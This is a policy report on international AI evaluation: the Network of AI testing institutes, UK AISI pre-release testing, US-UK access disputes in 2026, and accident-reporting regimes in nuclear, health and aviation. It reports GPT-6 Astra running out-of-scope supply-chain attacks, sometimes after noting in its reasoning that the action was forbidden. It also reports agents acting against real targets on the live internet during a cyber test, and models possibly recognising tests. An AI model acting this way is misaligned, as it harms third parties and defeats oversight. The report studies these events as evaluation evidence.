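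The United States does not seem to have been leaving the Network. The testers in the third exercise used the US center's version of one of the hacking benchmarks, and the center hosted the San Diego meeting five months later. NIST says it takes part partly to advance practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence." The other members completed the exercise without an American team, which is modest evidence of the Network's resilience.

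They could do so partly because the work already depended on very few institutes. Only Singapore and the United Kingdom ran models in all three exercises, and Australia did so in the last two. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring rules. The documents do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose this division of work or lacked the means to do more. In either case, losing Singapore or the United Kingdom would weaken the Network's ability to run joint tests far more than one would expect for a group of ten members.

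### What the members agreed

The members published their first points of consensus in February 2026, based on the San Diego discussions, and few competent testers would object to any of them. They agreed that evaluators should state the purpose of a test, describe it well enough for others to repeat, check transcripts for errors, and report each evaluation separately with its uncertainties. Evaluators should also decide whether to measure the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use, consider different languages and cultures, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

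They left five questions open, including whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability might lead to harm, what evaluators with limited resources should do first, and how flexible a reporting template should be. They agreed that testers should examine whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but did not agree on how.

The remaining question is how much to share, and it most affects cooperation between governments. Describing a test in detail helps another team repeat it, but may also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. Canada's institute later proposed that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on biological weapons and details of jailbreaks. France wrote about priorities and Singapore about testing whole systems, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions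 in AI measurement* (2026). These papers give the views of individual institutes and do not commit the other members.

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, when they met in Seoul in July 2026. The guide is for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organizations developed. To address the problem of conflicting scores, it advises evaluators who compare models to always grade the answers by the same criteria. Whether they should also use identical prompts and settings depends on their purpose, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do.

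The guide also recommends that evaluators normally use 70 to 80 percent of the test questions to adjust prompts and settings, and keep the rest for the final score. Otherwise they may end up with a prompt that works only on the questions they used to adjust it. They should record which company's servers ran the model, because two providers can offer the same model with materially different capabilities. They should also check whether models cheat, for example by finding the answers online, or show signs of recognizing a test.

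Some of the members' advice goes further than the 2025 exercises. They cite UK AISI research in which larger token budgets raised success rates on cybersecurity tasks. This suggests extra tokens helped so little in the third exercise because of the models and puzzles the testers used, and that other teams should not treat 2.5 million tokens as a safe limit.

The guide covers only tests that a computer can grade, mainly tests of capability. It excludes agents and attempts to break safeguards, although the members had tested safeguards in February 2025 and agents that July. It also excludes measures of how a model tends to behave and studies of how much a model helps a human carry out a task. The members intend to give particular attention to agents next.

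The guide is voluntary advice about what evaluators "should" do, with no inspections or penalties. Some of its principles have more force elsewhere, such as in the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The guide may still influence testers if customers or regulators come to expect them to follow it, but it is too recent to tell whether that will happen. It builds heavily on draft guidance from NIST, so the United States has considerably influenced the agreed method despite missing the third exercise.

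### Shared software

Software can make testers more consistent without a formal agreement. UK AISI's Inspect is an open-source program that sends tasks to a model, handles errors, and records what happened. It includes many public benchmarks, and evaluators can replace one part of a test, such as the model or the scoring method, without rewriting the rest. In the hacking strand of the third exercise, UK AISI proposed code that translated each model's messages and tool calls into Inspect's standard format. Singapore used its own open-source program, Moonshot, for the other strand and for the second exercise. It also published the second exercise's datasets through Moonshot.

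Code settles many small decisions that a written guide leaves to the reader. Testers whose governments are not in the Network can also download it without asking anyone. But two teams that run the same program can still disagree if they choose different judges or budgets, and an error in a shared benchmark will mislead both. The misnamed file in the hacking puzzle is a minor error of this kind.

### Can governments take this task over?

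For models that are already available, governments can do most of this work, and to a large extent already do. They have published their methods, including settings, scoring rules and faults in their own tests, in enough detail for outsiders to criticize. This is good evidence of technical depth, and it is more than the Frontier Model Forum has disclosed about its members' exchanges. However, while the testers in the 2024 pilot reported results for a named model, the two reports from 2025 do not show which model got which score. Readers therefore cannot tell whose product failed, and developers have little reason to respond.

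Slowness is a greater weakness. The members took about seven months after the San Diego meeting to produce a guide on the simplest kind of test, and they have published no joint exercise since July 2025. Developers can change their own tests whenever they train a new model. An official channel could still be fast enough for general principles, which stay useful from one model to the next, but it is too slow to be the only place where testers work out how to examine a new kind of agent.

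It is harder for governments to learn about unreleased models. None of the Network's reports describes a test of one. OpenAI and Anthropic also used released models when they tested each other's models in 2025, so this gap isn't limited to governments. But a developer's own staff work with a model for months before anyone else sees it. They know which prompts bring out its abilities, and may know whether its training data contained the test questions. The Network acknowledges part of this dependence on developers in its guide, where it tells evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference. No such score exists for a model that only its developer has tested. Governments can learn more if developers give them early access, but developers would still have to explain what they had already tried.

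While developers remain private, government testers could therefore take over work on common methods, shared software and comparisons of public models, but developers would still need to help design tests for their newest systems. If a government took control of a frontier developer, institutes could still compare results on models that anyone can download, since they need no developer's permission. But that government would probably keep secret the best ways of drawing out its newest model's abilities, and foreign testers would then have no company staff to ask.

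## Letting a foreign government test a model before release

The Network's joint exercises used models that were already available. A test before release is more useful, because the developer can still repair a safeguard, limit who gets the model or cancel the launch. It is also harder to arrange, because the company has to give a government access to an unreleased model. The United Kingdom is the main example of a government testing foreign models this way. UK AISI had begun such tests by February 2024, and the most capable models it examines come from American companies.

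### The agreement

Before pre-deployment testing starts, the developer and the testers have to agree on which models are covered, how long the testers get, who may read the findings and what the testers may publish. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the British and American institutes as voluntary. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

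In April 2024 the two governments' institutes also agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. According to UK AISI, by the end of that year they had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release. But neither government owned a frontier model, so they could only share access that a company had already granted.

Voluntary agreements probably make it easier for companies to start sharing, since they can stop if it goes badly. But the agreements also let a company choose which models to submit, and outsiders can't easily check which ones it chose. In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British minister Kanishka Narayan declined to say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had submitted their latest models, replying that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing.

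### Four levels of access

The agreement also has to specify how much of the model the testers can see and change. Access has roughly four levels, and a test may combine several.

| Level of access | What testers can detect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface, as customers will have it | Whether the finished safeguards stop misuse | Testers mistake a refusal for an inability |
| Reduced safeguards | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | Testers run a dangerous system with less protection |
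| Visible reasoning | Whether the model understood its instructions or suspected a test | A leak helps rivals copy the model, and the reasoning may mislead |
| Weights | Whether retraining removes safeguards or brings out hidden abilities | A thief could keep and run the model indefinitely |

Suppose testers ask a model 50 dangerous questions through the ordinary interface, and it refuses them all. They learn that its safeguards block those prompts, but not whether the model could have answered. If it could, someone who finds a jailbreak would get the answers. With the safeguards reduced, the testers can measure the model's ability directly, but the result overstates the danger of the product that customers will use. They need both kinds of access to judge how much protection the safeguards add.

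Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning can help testers tell whether a model misunderstood its instructions or deliberately broke them, though it isn't a complete record of what produced the behavior.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without its developer, so companies guard them closely. For example, OpenAI encrypts the checkpoints of its GPT-6 Astra, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of training. But ITPro reports that the private evaluators OpenAI invited into its offices in November 2026 can use checkpoints, source code and training data where their work requires it. A company can grant this access more safely on its own premises than by sending the same material to a government abroad.

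### Tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but considered it too powerful for general release. One of UK AISI's tests of its hacking ability used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73 percent of its attempts at expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

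The puzzles test single skills, so UK AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a different simulation involving industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so the failure is weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

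UK AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

The British government told the House of Lords in June that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organizations with access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). UK AISI published its Mythos Preview results within two weeks of the announcement. By mid-May it had tested a newer version, which completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the company attack could easily be chance. But no model had finished the industrial simulation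 before, so the April result was out of date in about a month. A single test before release is therefore not enough if the developer keeps improving the model afterwards.

The test of GPT-6 Astra instead examined whether the model would stay within its instructions. UK AISI gave it a security task inside a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. UK AISI recorded how often the model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against targets outside the task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, though it had fewer runs.

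Astra still attacked occasionally after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope. In some runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that an action was out of bounds and then took it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Access to the reasoning clearly helped here, because a count of attacks alone would not have shown whether the model had misread its task.

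UK AISI considers the experiment's main weakness to be that Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial and behaved differently as a result. The 29.2 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the public product would attack anyone, especially since that product has its safeguards on. The comparison with the older models is more informative, but it would also be misleading if some models recognize a simulation more readily than others.

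UK AISI tested Astra before its release began on September 3 and published the findings on September 28. At about the same time, OpenAI cancelled its planned follow-up, GPT-6.1 Astra, also over problems with staying in scope. OpenAI made that decision after its own tests, so the cancellation isn't evidence that the British findings stopped a launch.

### Security and testing time

A government that removes a model's safeguards takes on some of the danger. On July 28, 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the live internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI,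 Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 documented actions.

UK AISI disclosed the incident a week later and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) describes the changes the institute made over the next two months: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs them. It resumed most of its work around October 1. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, so the tighter limits make the tests somewhat less realistic.

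Testers also need time, because a rushed test can underestimate a model. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a shorter test with a lower limit would have made it look less capable. Building a suitable test takes much longer than running it. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted weakness, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, OpenAI's next model solved it on the first try.

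Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. None of the runs had internet access. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and GPT-6 Astra about 43 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so even a skilled team can't do this kind of test in an afternoon. The result is also flawed because a configuration error let the models start further inside the network than UK AISI intended, and no human defenders opposed them.

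With a longer testing period, the developer may have to postpone its launch and let more outsiders handle the unreleased model, and competitors may release theirs first. A company that gives a government only a few days before release can still claim to have cooperated, but the testers will have little chance of finding a problem that takes weeks to uncover.

### What happens to the findings

A confidential report to the developer is often more useful than publication, at least until the developer has fixed the problem. In 2025 the American institute received early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and kept testing it after release. It found two unknown vulnerabilities. The testers at first thought nobody could exploit them, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI says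 its work with the two institutes led to stronger safeguards.

This is good evidence of technical depth, although the company is describing its own partnership and the testers found the flaws in a product already on sale. UK AISI's pre-release work has also identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who take the figure from a government report. Developers can usually fix these vulnerabilities, but a tendency to exceed instructions, such as UK AISI found in Astra, is harder to correct because it comes from the model's training. Testers therefore have to report it earlier to give the developer time to act before launch.

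Publishing the findings lets other governments, customers and researchers use them. UK AISI published unflattering results for Mythos Preview and Astra and named both models, which is strong evidence of its candor. The Network's 2025 reports, by contrast, concealed which model got which score. UK AISI's public reports still have to omit some details that an attacker could use, so readers depend on its judgment about what to leave out.

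Parliament has had trouble questioning UK AISI in person. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that UK AISI took almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, then offered a date when members would be away.

### The June suspension

The US government can cut off foreign users, and did so in June 2026. That month the White House published an executive order that foresees a voluntary preview of certain new models for the US government before any other trusted partner. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. Ten days after the order, and three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the government issued a directive restricting access to the company's latest models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The reasons included concerns about technologies essential to national security and a disputed jailbreak.

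The directive barred foreign nationals from the models. A member of the House of Lords said that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, but this is the member's own claim, not an official account. The administration later let the company restore access. UK AISI was running Mythos 5 by July 28, so any interruption to its testing had ended by then. The suspension affected many more people than just government testers. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) describes a white paper that treats a possible second withdrawal as a threat to Britain's ability to defend its critical infrastructure.

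### The dispute of autumn 2026

In early September, Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to its new Mythos 5.1 model. It was the first time the company had left UK AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of US organizations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but noted that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

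A likely explanation emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico found that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before the models went to partners, and that it did this with every new frontier model "because they're American companies." A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

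The official's explanation doesn't fully fit the earlier cases. Only weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that UK AISI also had access to Mythos 5, although Anthropic had restricted that model to selected US organizations too. Perhaps US testers had finished with those models in time for UK AISI to test them too, or perhaps the administration began to enforce the rule more strictly in September. Neither Anthropic nor the White House has explained publicly why Mythos 5.1 was treated differently.

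The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan, by then Britain's AI minister, announced that UK AISI would keep pre-release access to the most powerful models. He had lobbied Washington for the change, and he also credited talks between ministers and technology executives at a recent summit with King Charles. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome," as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports.

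UK AISI's access to OpenAI's models continued. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that, according to OpenAI, UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. But OpenAI is not known to have withheld a model in September, so a pre-release test of Anthropic's next Mythos model would be a better sign that the reversal has worked.

The White House asked only that US testers go first, which was less drastic than a ban. The British lose a few days if the US testers finish quickly, but if US testing lasts until the launch date, the British cannot test the model before release unless the company agrees to delay the launch.

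### Two very unequal institutes

The American testers who would go first have far less money than their British counterparts. CAISSI, the US testing center, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The Greek news site Reporter.gr puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government promised it another £120 million in October 2026. AP calls the American center "tiny," while UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff.

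CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director, then fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISSI's parent institute, is now also its acting director. Two White House officials have helped manage the center since about April, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). One is National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office reportedly asked the companies to put US testing first. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

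Some critics told AP that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closer contact with the president might bring CAISSI more influence and money. Both could be true, since a better-funded center might also have less freedom to publish.

CAISSI published a joint assessment with UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 as late as July, but by August Congress was asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. It has also worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 models on them and published the results, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This work is useful, but it doesn't give foreign governments CAISSI's own judgment of a new model.

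A rule that puts CAISI first places the smaller and less open institute ahead of the British one, which has more resources. The US government may still have good reasons to see a model early. Its agencies hold classified knowledge about weapons and about weaknesses in American networks, and they can act on a warning there. But British testers could work on the model at the same time.

### What other governments can get

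The European Union has legal powers that Britain lacks. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether its provider complies with the law or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could impose such fines from August 2026.

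However, the law applies only to models offered in Europe and gives the Commission no general right to test every model before launch. A developer can avoid the law by withholding a model from Europe, and Washington could also require this, as it did for foreign users in June. The threat of fines may make companies less candid with the Commission than with UK AISI, which can only give advice.

Most other governments depend on what the companies or the British choose to pass on. UK AISI has agreed with Australia's institute to share research findings and work on evaluation methods, and with Germany to study and manage the risks of advanced AI. Neither agreement guarantees access to an unreleased American model, and the Network gives its members no right to such access.

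Some British critics want powers closer to the EU's. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, has called for a regulator that could compel access for testing and set conditions for public release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In May, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained in Parliament that UK AISI's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualized images, according to Westminster Brief. Access alone can't stop a release, so a law requiring companies to act on the findings would address her complaint better than one that only gave testers access to more models.

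### A favor that Washington can veto

For now, pre-deployment access depends mainly on a company's willingness to grant it, and the company's home government can veto it. Anthropic chose to let the British government test its models, but a single request from the White House was apparently enough to make it withhold one. The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes did not prevent this. British ministers later persuaded Washington to withdraw its objection. This diplomacy restored the companies' permission to cooperate but did not oblige them to.

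The companies also benefit from the arrangement, which makes it more durable than a favor. UK AISI finds flaws that the companies want to fix, and a test by a respected government body may reassure their customers. These benefits gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to resume cooperation once Washington allowed it.

Government testers can already do the technical work very well. UK AISI has examined models before release, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not do in their 2025 exchange, and it has published damaging results about those models. A government may also be a more suitable tester than a rival developer, which could use what it learns to compete. However, government testing lacks resilience. The September dispute took about five weeks to resolve, which is quick for diplomacy, but developers can release several models in that time.

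If the US government controlled American models, it would routinely decide whether foreign governments could test them. It might grant a British request in return for British intelligence or help with finding vulnerabilities. The 2024 agreement would then matter more than it does now, because the government that signed it would also control the models.

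## How states warn each other of nuclear, disease and aviation accidents

Testers who examine an AI model before release try to find dangers before they cause harm. After an accident, the task is to warn everyone it might affect, and governments have decades of practice at this in other fields. They have a treaty on nuclear accidents, the World Health Organization's (WHO) reporting system for disease outbreaks, and the International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) common rules for investigating plane crashes. All three make a state responsible for reporting, even when a private company had the accident, but states have been much more candid under some of these systems than others.

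### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on April 26, 1986. The authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next afternoon but warned no foreign government. On the morning of April 28, a worker at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometers away, set off a radiation alarm. The Swedes first looked for a leak at their own plant, but found none and saw that the wind had come from the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats then asked the Soviet government, which at first denied knowing of any accident. At 9 p.m. that day, almost 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences admitting to one.

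The members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) five months after the Chernobyl explosion. Governments can evidently agree on reporting rules quickly when a recent disaster has made the need clear.

The Convention requires a state to give notice if an accident at one of its nuclear facilities, public or private, releases radioactive material or is likely to. This applies only if the material has crossed a border, or could cross one, in amounts that could affect safety in another state. The rule covers reactors, fuel plants and waste stores, as well as the transport of nuclear material and the radioactive sources used in hospitals, factories and spacecraft.

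The state must first report "forthwith" the accident, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then promptly send the information other countries need to limit the harm: the facility involved, the known or assumed cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, the monitoring results, and any measures to protect the public. It has to send only what it has at the time, but must add to this as the emergency develops. An unfinished investigation therefore doesn't justify delaying the first notice, though governments could still disagree about how soon "forthwith" is, because no limit in hours is set.

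These details should let a neighboring country forecast where the fallout will land and decide whether to warn people about contaminated milk or vegetables. They may not be enough for an operator of the same kind of reactor elsewhere to find the same fault, because the Convention mainly covers the release and its effects across the border.

The notice goes to the IAEA and to the states that the accident may physically affect. The IAEA passes it on to its other members. Every party must keep a contact point available at all times. The IAEA mostly relays information, and the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* gives it no power to inspect the site or demand an answer from a government that stays silent. A state can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless the other side opted out of those procedures when it joined.

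The Convention's list of facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons. It does include "any nuclear reactor wherever located," with no stated exception for military reactors. States "may" give notice of accidents outside the list, but the Convention does not require it. The five recognized nuclear powers of the time, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, promised to report accidents with weapons too, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they have kept that promise.

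In early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission. An informal network of European laboratories compared measurements and found almost no other radioactive substances, which suggested that the source was a plant that reprocesses spent fuel rather than a damaged reactor. Calculations from wind data pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses fuel. The IAEA asked its members for information, and none reported an accident. Russia's weather service confirmed in November that it had measured very high levels in the region, but Rosatom, the state company that owns Mayak, denied that anything had gone wrong there.

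Outside detection established roughly what had happened and where, but it didn't lead Russia to admit the accident. Russia may not have broken the Convention, because notice is compulsory only when a release could affect safety abroad, and the levels over the rest of Europe were too low to endanger health. A government that wants to stay quiet can decide for itself that an accident falls below the threshold.

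Chernobyl and the ruthenium release give a somewhat too gloomy picture of how governments behave, because silence attracts more attention than prompt notice. Japan, for example, informed the IAEA about the emergency at Fukushima on the day of the earthquake in March 2011. But the tsunami was already on television around the world, and the plant's operator took about two months to confirm that reactor fuel had melted.

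### Disease outbreaks

WHO's older reporting rules covered only a few named diseases. After the 2003 epidemic of SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), WHO members replaced them with the much broader *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)*, which came into force in June 2007.

Some diseases are always reportable. The *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, a flowchart attached to the Regulations, lists smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. For other events, officials ask four questions:

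- Does the event seriously affect public health?
- Is it unusual, or did nobody expect it?
- Could it easily spread to other countries?
- Are other governments likely to limit travel or trade because of it?

If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO, even if it doesn't know the cause. A cluster of severe pneumonia that doctors can't explain would usually qualify on the first two questions alone, so the test works for new diseases. The last question is a little awkward, because expected trade restrictions count towards the duty to report, and the report may cause those restrictions.

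According to WHO's *Reporting events*, countries should assess an event within 48 hours and then notify WHO within 24. But Article 6 of the International Health Regulations, in the text published by the Council of the EU, sets no time limit for the assessment, and the 24 hours start only when the assessment is complete. A slow or reluctant government can therefore delay its own deadline. During negotiations on amending the Regulations, the United States, India and New Zealand proposed adding the 48-hour limit to Article 6, and Russia and Malaysia suggested similar wording, according to a compilation by WHO (2023). The amended article does not include the 48-hour limit.

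A government that is willing to warn others may still need internal approval first. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the office that handles contact with WHO seeks approval from the health ministry before it reports a confirmed case of a listed disease. It may discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO before confirmation, which reduces the delay.

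Unlike the nuclear treaty, the Regulations have a procedure for when a government does not report a danger. WHO may use reports from other sources, such as news articles, doctors and laboratories. It must then ask the government to verify them, and the government must send at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate, WHO may share what it knows with other countries if the risk is large enough to justify it. Other countries must also tell WHO about signs of danger abroad, such as the arrival of an infected traveler.

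#### The first weeks of COVID-19

On December 27, 2019, a hospital doctor in Wuhan reported several unexplained cases of pneumonia to local health officials. The city's health commission published a notice about the cluster on December 31, and WHO's office in China found it on the commission's website. Internet monitoring also alerted WHO to the outbreak that day. On January 1, WHO asked the Chinese government to verify the outbreak, and officials sent information on January 3.

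Whether China reported on time depends on when the 72 hours began. The government was four days late if they began with the doctor's report, which made the deadline December 30, but just in time if they began with the public notice. Its response to the request for verification is easier to judge because the date of the request is known. China had 24 hours to answer and took about two days.

The government was less candid about what followed. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but none published a genome until January 11, when a team in Shanghai did so without official permission. The next day, the authorities ordered the team's laboratory to close for "rectification." Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until January 20, a week after Thailand confirmed a case in a traveler from Wuhan. The two-day delay in answering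 WHO probably did much less harm than the delays in releasing the genome and confirming the spread between people.

The Chinese government answered the question WHO asked, but WHO could not make it disclose the rest of what it knew. WHO had no right to send inspectors into Wuhan without permission and no power to penalize the government.

Reporting quickly can also hurt the country that does it. In November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and their government reported it to WHO almost immediately. Within days, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and others restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa complained that they were punishing it for good science. The Regulations are meant to limit unnecessary restrictions, but WHO cannot enforce those limits either, so the next government to find a variant may hesitate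 to report it.

#### Amendments and the American withdrawal

On June 1, 2024, WHO's members adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations that added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency." The amendments took effect for most countries on September 19, 2025, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). Countries that had not accepted an earlier change to the timetable had until September 19, 2026 (WHO, 2024).

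The United States rejected the amendments on July 18, 2025, one day before the deadline. The US Department of Health and Human Services claimed in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. This seems wrong, because the Regulations define WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's complaint that the wording was vague and broad is easier to defend.

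Six months later, the administration announced that the United States had left WHO. It cited WHO's handling of COVID-19 as one reason and said it had already stopped funding WHO and withdrawn US staff, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). WHO replied that the decision made both the United States and the world less safe. By May 2026, WHO had still not confirmed the withdrawal. Its constitution has no exit clause, and the United States had reserved a right to leave only if it paid what it owed, which by then was about $260 million. Diplomats preferred to leave the matter vague, according to The Standard's *WHO kicks off annual assembly amid hantavirus, Ebola crises* (2026).

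The Regulations bind 196 states, two more than WHO has members, so a country can take part in the reporting system without belonging to the organization. Whether the United States intends to do so is unclear. WHO has had to cut its budget and staff, but it kept working through outbreaks of hantavirus and Ebola that spring. The system survived the loss of its most powerful member, but WHO is weaker and the system's link to American health agencies is uncertain.

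### Air accidents

Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, sets out who investigates an air accident and who may help. ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024) is the current, thirteenth edition and has much the same structure as the previous one (2020).

Under the aviation rules, an accident is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers major damage, goes missing or cannot be reached. The rules also cover a "serious incident," in which an accident was highly probable but did not happen. ICAO notes that the two differ "only in the result." Near misses therefore count as useful evidence in aviation, whereas the nuclear treaty does not require states to report a near miss that never threatened to release radioactive material.

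The country where an accident happens must notify up to four others: the country that registered the aircraft, the country where the airline is based, and the countries whose companies designed and assembled the aircraft. It must also notify ICAO if the aircraft is a jet or weighs more than 2,250 kilograms. It must send these notices with a minimum of delay, without waiting for missing details. For example, if a Turkish airline was flying an aircraft designed and built by an American company, owned by an Irish leasing company and registered in Ireland, and it crashed in Kenya, Kenya would have to notify Turkey, Ireland and the United States.

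#### How manufacturers join the investigation

The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, although it can delegate the work. Each of the four other countries may appoint a representative. The countries of design and manufacture may also appoint advisers whom the manufacturer proposes. In the Kenyan example, engineers from the American company would work under an American official, who would work under a Kenyan investigator.

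Representatives may visit the site, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses and help read the flight recorders. They see all relevant evidence and take part in discussions of the cause, and their advisers may join in as far as the representatives need them. In return, they must share what they know and may not reveal findings without the lead country's consent, except that representatives can report to their own governments so that those governments can act on a danger.

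The arrangement grew out of a practical need. According to the foreword of ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010), ICAO's members asked at a 1962 assembly in Rome how investigators could make the best use of experts from the country that built an aircraft. They also wanted that country to be told promptly about anything that cast doubt on the safety of a design. A government running an investigation could hardly replace the people who knew how the aircraft worked, and Annex 13 gives them a role without putting them in charge.

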